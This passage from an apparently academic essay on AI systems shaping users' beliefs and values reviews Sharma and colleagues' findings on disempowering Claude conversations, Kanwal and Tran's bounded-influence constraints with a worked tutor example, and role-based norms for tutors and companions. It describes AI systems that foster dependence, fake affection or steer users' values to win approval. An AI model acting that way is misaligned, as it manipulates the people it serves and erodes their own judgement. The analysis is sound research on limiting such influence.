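These rates are low, but at a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the severe cases, users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, accepted the AI's verdict, and ended relationships because of it.

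The classifier's ratings are approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe), but a classifier could reach that figure while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. An earlier screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered.

It is much harder to tell whether a value judgement is authentic. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts usually don't reveal a person's authentic values, so they mainly measure potential. The classifier can detect that a user keeps asking "am I wrong?" and accepting the answer, but not whether she has given up her own judgement or found an adviser who sees things as she does.

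Regret is also an unreliable sign that an AI has led someone away from their own values. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later complained that "it wasn't me". This might mean that the message went against their values, or only that it went badly. If a conversation changed someone's values completely, she would agree with the result and not regret it. The transcript could look just like one in which the AI had helped her express what she already thought. We can check a belief about a government plot against the facts even if the believer has no doubts, but we have no similar way to check values.

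So we can learn very little from the absence of detected cases in the middle row of the table, as Sharma and colleagues accept. To learn more, researchers would need a record of each person's values from before she used the system. That record would show only what she valued earlier, so someone would still have to decide whether her later values were less authentically hers.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, probably because those signs often included expressions of regret. A company that trained its AI on immediate approval could therefore encourage potentially disempowering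 conversations that users don't yet regret.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training, favours disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 responses to each, and selected the ones the model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the rate of disempowering answers very much. This model didn't strongly reward the behaviour, but it didn't reliably discourage it either.

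The share of user-rated conversations that had disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. New versions of Claude may have contributed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Constraining influence

If we can't identify a person's authentic values, we might limit how much a system can change her instead of telling it which of her preferences to maximise. Kanwal and Tran propose something like this under the name Constructive Alignment. The system still acts to improve the person's estimated well-being, but designers restrict it to policies that meet certain constraints.

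The four layers of preference that Kanwal and Tran distinguish (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values) can all change, at different speeds, and they can conflict. Alice might want a burger while trying to lose weight, seeing herself as an athlete and valuing her health. The proposal has five constraints:

- Inner coherence keeps the total conflict between the layers below a set level.
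- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end of the period, would not much prefer some other course that was readily available.
- Bounded influence keeps her preferences close to how they would have developed under a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to increase, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of her options open the less sure it is of what she wants.

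Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, although designers could impose them on someone who has never thought about how her preferences should change.

The lonely man and his AI companion show why bounded influence matters. At first he wants to talk to the companion every evening but also values his friends, so two of his layers conflict. The companion could end the conflict by getting him to stop valuing his friends. At the end of the year he would endorse the result, and he might not have acquired any false beliefs about the facts. The duty to keep his options open would also weaken, because he would be telling the companion clearly what he wanted. Without a limit on how far the companion may change him, it could meet the other four constraints by changing him thoroughly.

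### How the baseline changes the verdict

Bounded influence compares a person's preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with what they would be under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. Let $\theta_t$ stand for her preferences at time $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the ways things might go, and $d$ for a measure of distance. The gap at time $t$ is

$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$

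and the policy is acceptable only if

$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B$ and $\Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$ for every $t$.

$B$ limits the total gap over the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one time. Kanwal and Tran do not specify either limit, the measure of distance, or the baseline.

Suppose an AI tutor teaches mathematics to a pupil whose interest in the subject starts at 4 out of 10. We set the budget at 4 and the largest permitted gap at 2. (All the numbers are made up.)

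| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest with the AI tutor | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Interest with no tutor | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Interest with a good human tutor | 5 | 6 | 8 | |
| Gap between AI tutor and no tutor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Gap between AI tutor and human tutor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline is no tutor, the AI tutor exceeds both limits, because the total gap is 6 and the gap in the third term is 3. It stays well within both limits when the baseline is a human tutor, although the pupil's experience is the same. With that baseline, a system that left her alone would count as influencing her too much, because her interest would differ from the baseline by 1, 2 and then 4, a total of 7.

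Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as the standard in education. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already developing in harmful ways, as in addiction. These judgements are sensible, but they don't follow from the formula. In education, for example, someone has to decide what a pupil should be able to expect before using the formula.

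The formula's $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as limiting the speed of change. The pupil's interest never rises by more than one point a term, but with no tutor as the baseline, these rises add up and exceed the limit in the third term. A limit on speed would have to cap how much the gap grows from one term to the next.

The budget penalises a change more the longer it lasts. Suppose the lessons stop after the third term and the pupil's interest stays at 7, when without a tutor it would have stayed at 4. Every later term adds another 3 to the total, so any permanent change will exceed any budget if the period is long enough. A shift that disappears within minutes, like the one Rahman and colleagues measured, would use up very little of the budget. Penalising lasting changes more heavily makes sense if the worry is manipulation, but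 a love of mathematics is worth more to the pupil because it lasts.

Averaging also creates a loophole. A chatbot could toss a coin before each conversation to decide whether to make the person one point stricter or one point more lenient. Her average rating would be the same as with no conversation, so the gap would be zero, even though the chatbot changed her judgement every time. Designers could close this loophole by measuring how far each possible outcome is from the baseline and averaging those distances.

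### Norms for a tutor and a companion

Now suppose the lonely man would want to see his friends five evenings a week without the companion. With it, he wants to see them four evenings a week after the first month, then three, then two. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, the same as between the AI tutor and no tutor. If we want to allow the tutor and restrain the companion, we need a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the change.

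*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences can't be the target for an AI system with a wide range of tasks, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and conflict between contexts. It proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should act as a good assistant would, rather than do whatever its user currently prefers.

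This works well for the tutor. We expect good tutors to try to interest pupils in their subject, including pupils who would rather be elsewhere. A tutor may refuse to give a pupil the answers she wants, because the pupil is there to learn. But a tutor who makes a pupil dependent in order to sell more lessons, or who tries to change her religion, goes beyond the role. A one-point change in the pupil's religious views would still be wrong, even though it might fit within the budget. The role determines which preferences the tutor may influence and for what purpose, and it also explains why a human tutor is a reasonable baseline.

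People have no similar agreement about what a companion is for. Sharma and colleagues found that users who were strongly attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and that many others treated it as a romantic partner. A good therapist helps a patient manage without therapy, whereas a romantic partner may hope to be needed for life. If the lonely man gives up his friends, a companion acting as his therapist has failed him, but the makers of one acting as his partner could say that couples often see less of their friends. A company that can choose the companion's role can therefore choose how much influence to allow itself.

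Some standards apply to all these roles, though. Therapists, partners and friends all do wrong if they fake affection to keep someone away from other people. That would be enough to condemn a companion that wins the man over this way, even if we never agree on what companions are for.

Existing roles can also be unjust. A community that expects wives to obey might agree that a good household assistant should train them to be obedient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give wives a say in the negotiation, but their upbringing may already have taught them to accept the role. Negotiated standards can then have the same problem of adapted preferences that individuals have, so we still need a way to judge how people came to agree.

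### What people ask for

Negotiation could start from what people say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI system. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views.

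The survey is a poor measure of how many people oppose being influenced. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recorded whether each answer asked for or rejected influence, but the same category covered complaints about bias, so a count of the rejections would mix people who don't want an AI to steer them with people who don't want slanted answers. The question was also open-ended, and the average answer was only 40 words long, so someone who didn't mention influence might still object to it strongly if asked directly. The human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the answers, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

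The answers are more useful for a distinction found in many of them between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. For influence, the default might be that a system doesn't try to change what its users care about, but a user can ask for help learning to enjoy exercise. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected don't count as such a request, because a user who likes an answer hasn't agreed to let the system change her values.

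### When a limit blocks a welcome change

A limit on influence is less drastic than a ban, but one strict enough to prevent manipulation will still block some welcome changes. For example, curing Steven's depression would exceed almost any limit that measures influence by comparison with leaving him alone.

His case is fairly easy to accommodate, because he can ask for the treatment and doctors have a recognised role that includes changing patients in this way. Designers could set a wider limit for a medical system, or use good treatment as the baseline, without giving a shopping assistant the same freedom. Kanwal and Tran likewise want stricter requirements for systems with more influence, and would allow simpler rules for simple systems with slight and passing effects.

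But a request made at the start can't cover everything that follows. A person may ask for help with exercise and find a year later that it leaves her little time for friends. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically. These checks would be most useful if the assistant reminded her what she originally wanted, instead of only asking whether she is happy to continue.

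The harder cases involve people who would never ask. The person in Happy Parent doesn't want to adopt, and an AI system that respects her default will leave her with a child-free life rated at 12 when she could have had one she rated at 128. That is a real loss, but the limit applies only to the system's influence. She can still change in other ways, such as by spending a year helping with her friends' children and discovering that she loves it.

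This reply is weaker for people with few other influences. A pupil whose school has no mathematics teacher may have no way to discover the subject except through an AI tutor, and she won't ask for help learning to love a subject she barely knows. If designers measure the tutor's influence against what would happen without it, the limit will be strictest for the pupils who have most to gain. A human tutor is a better baseline for her, even though none is available.
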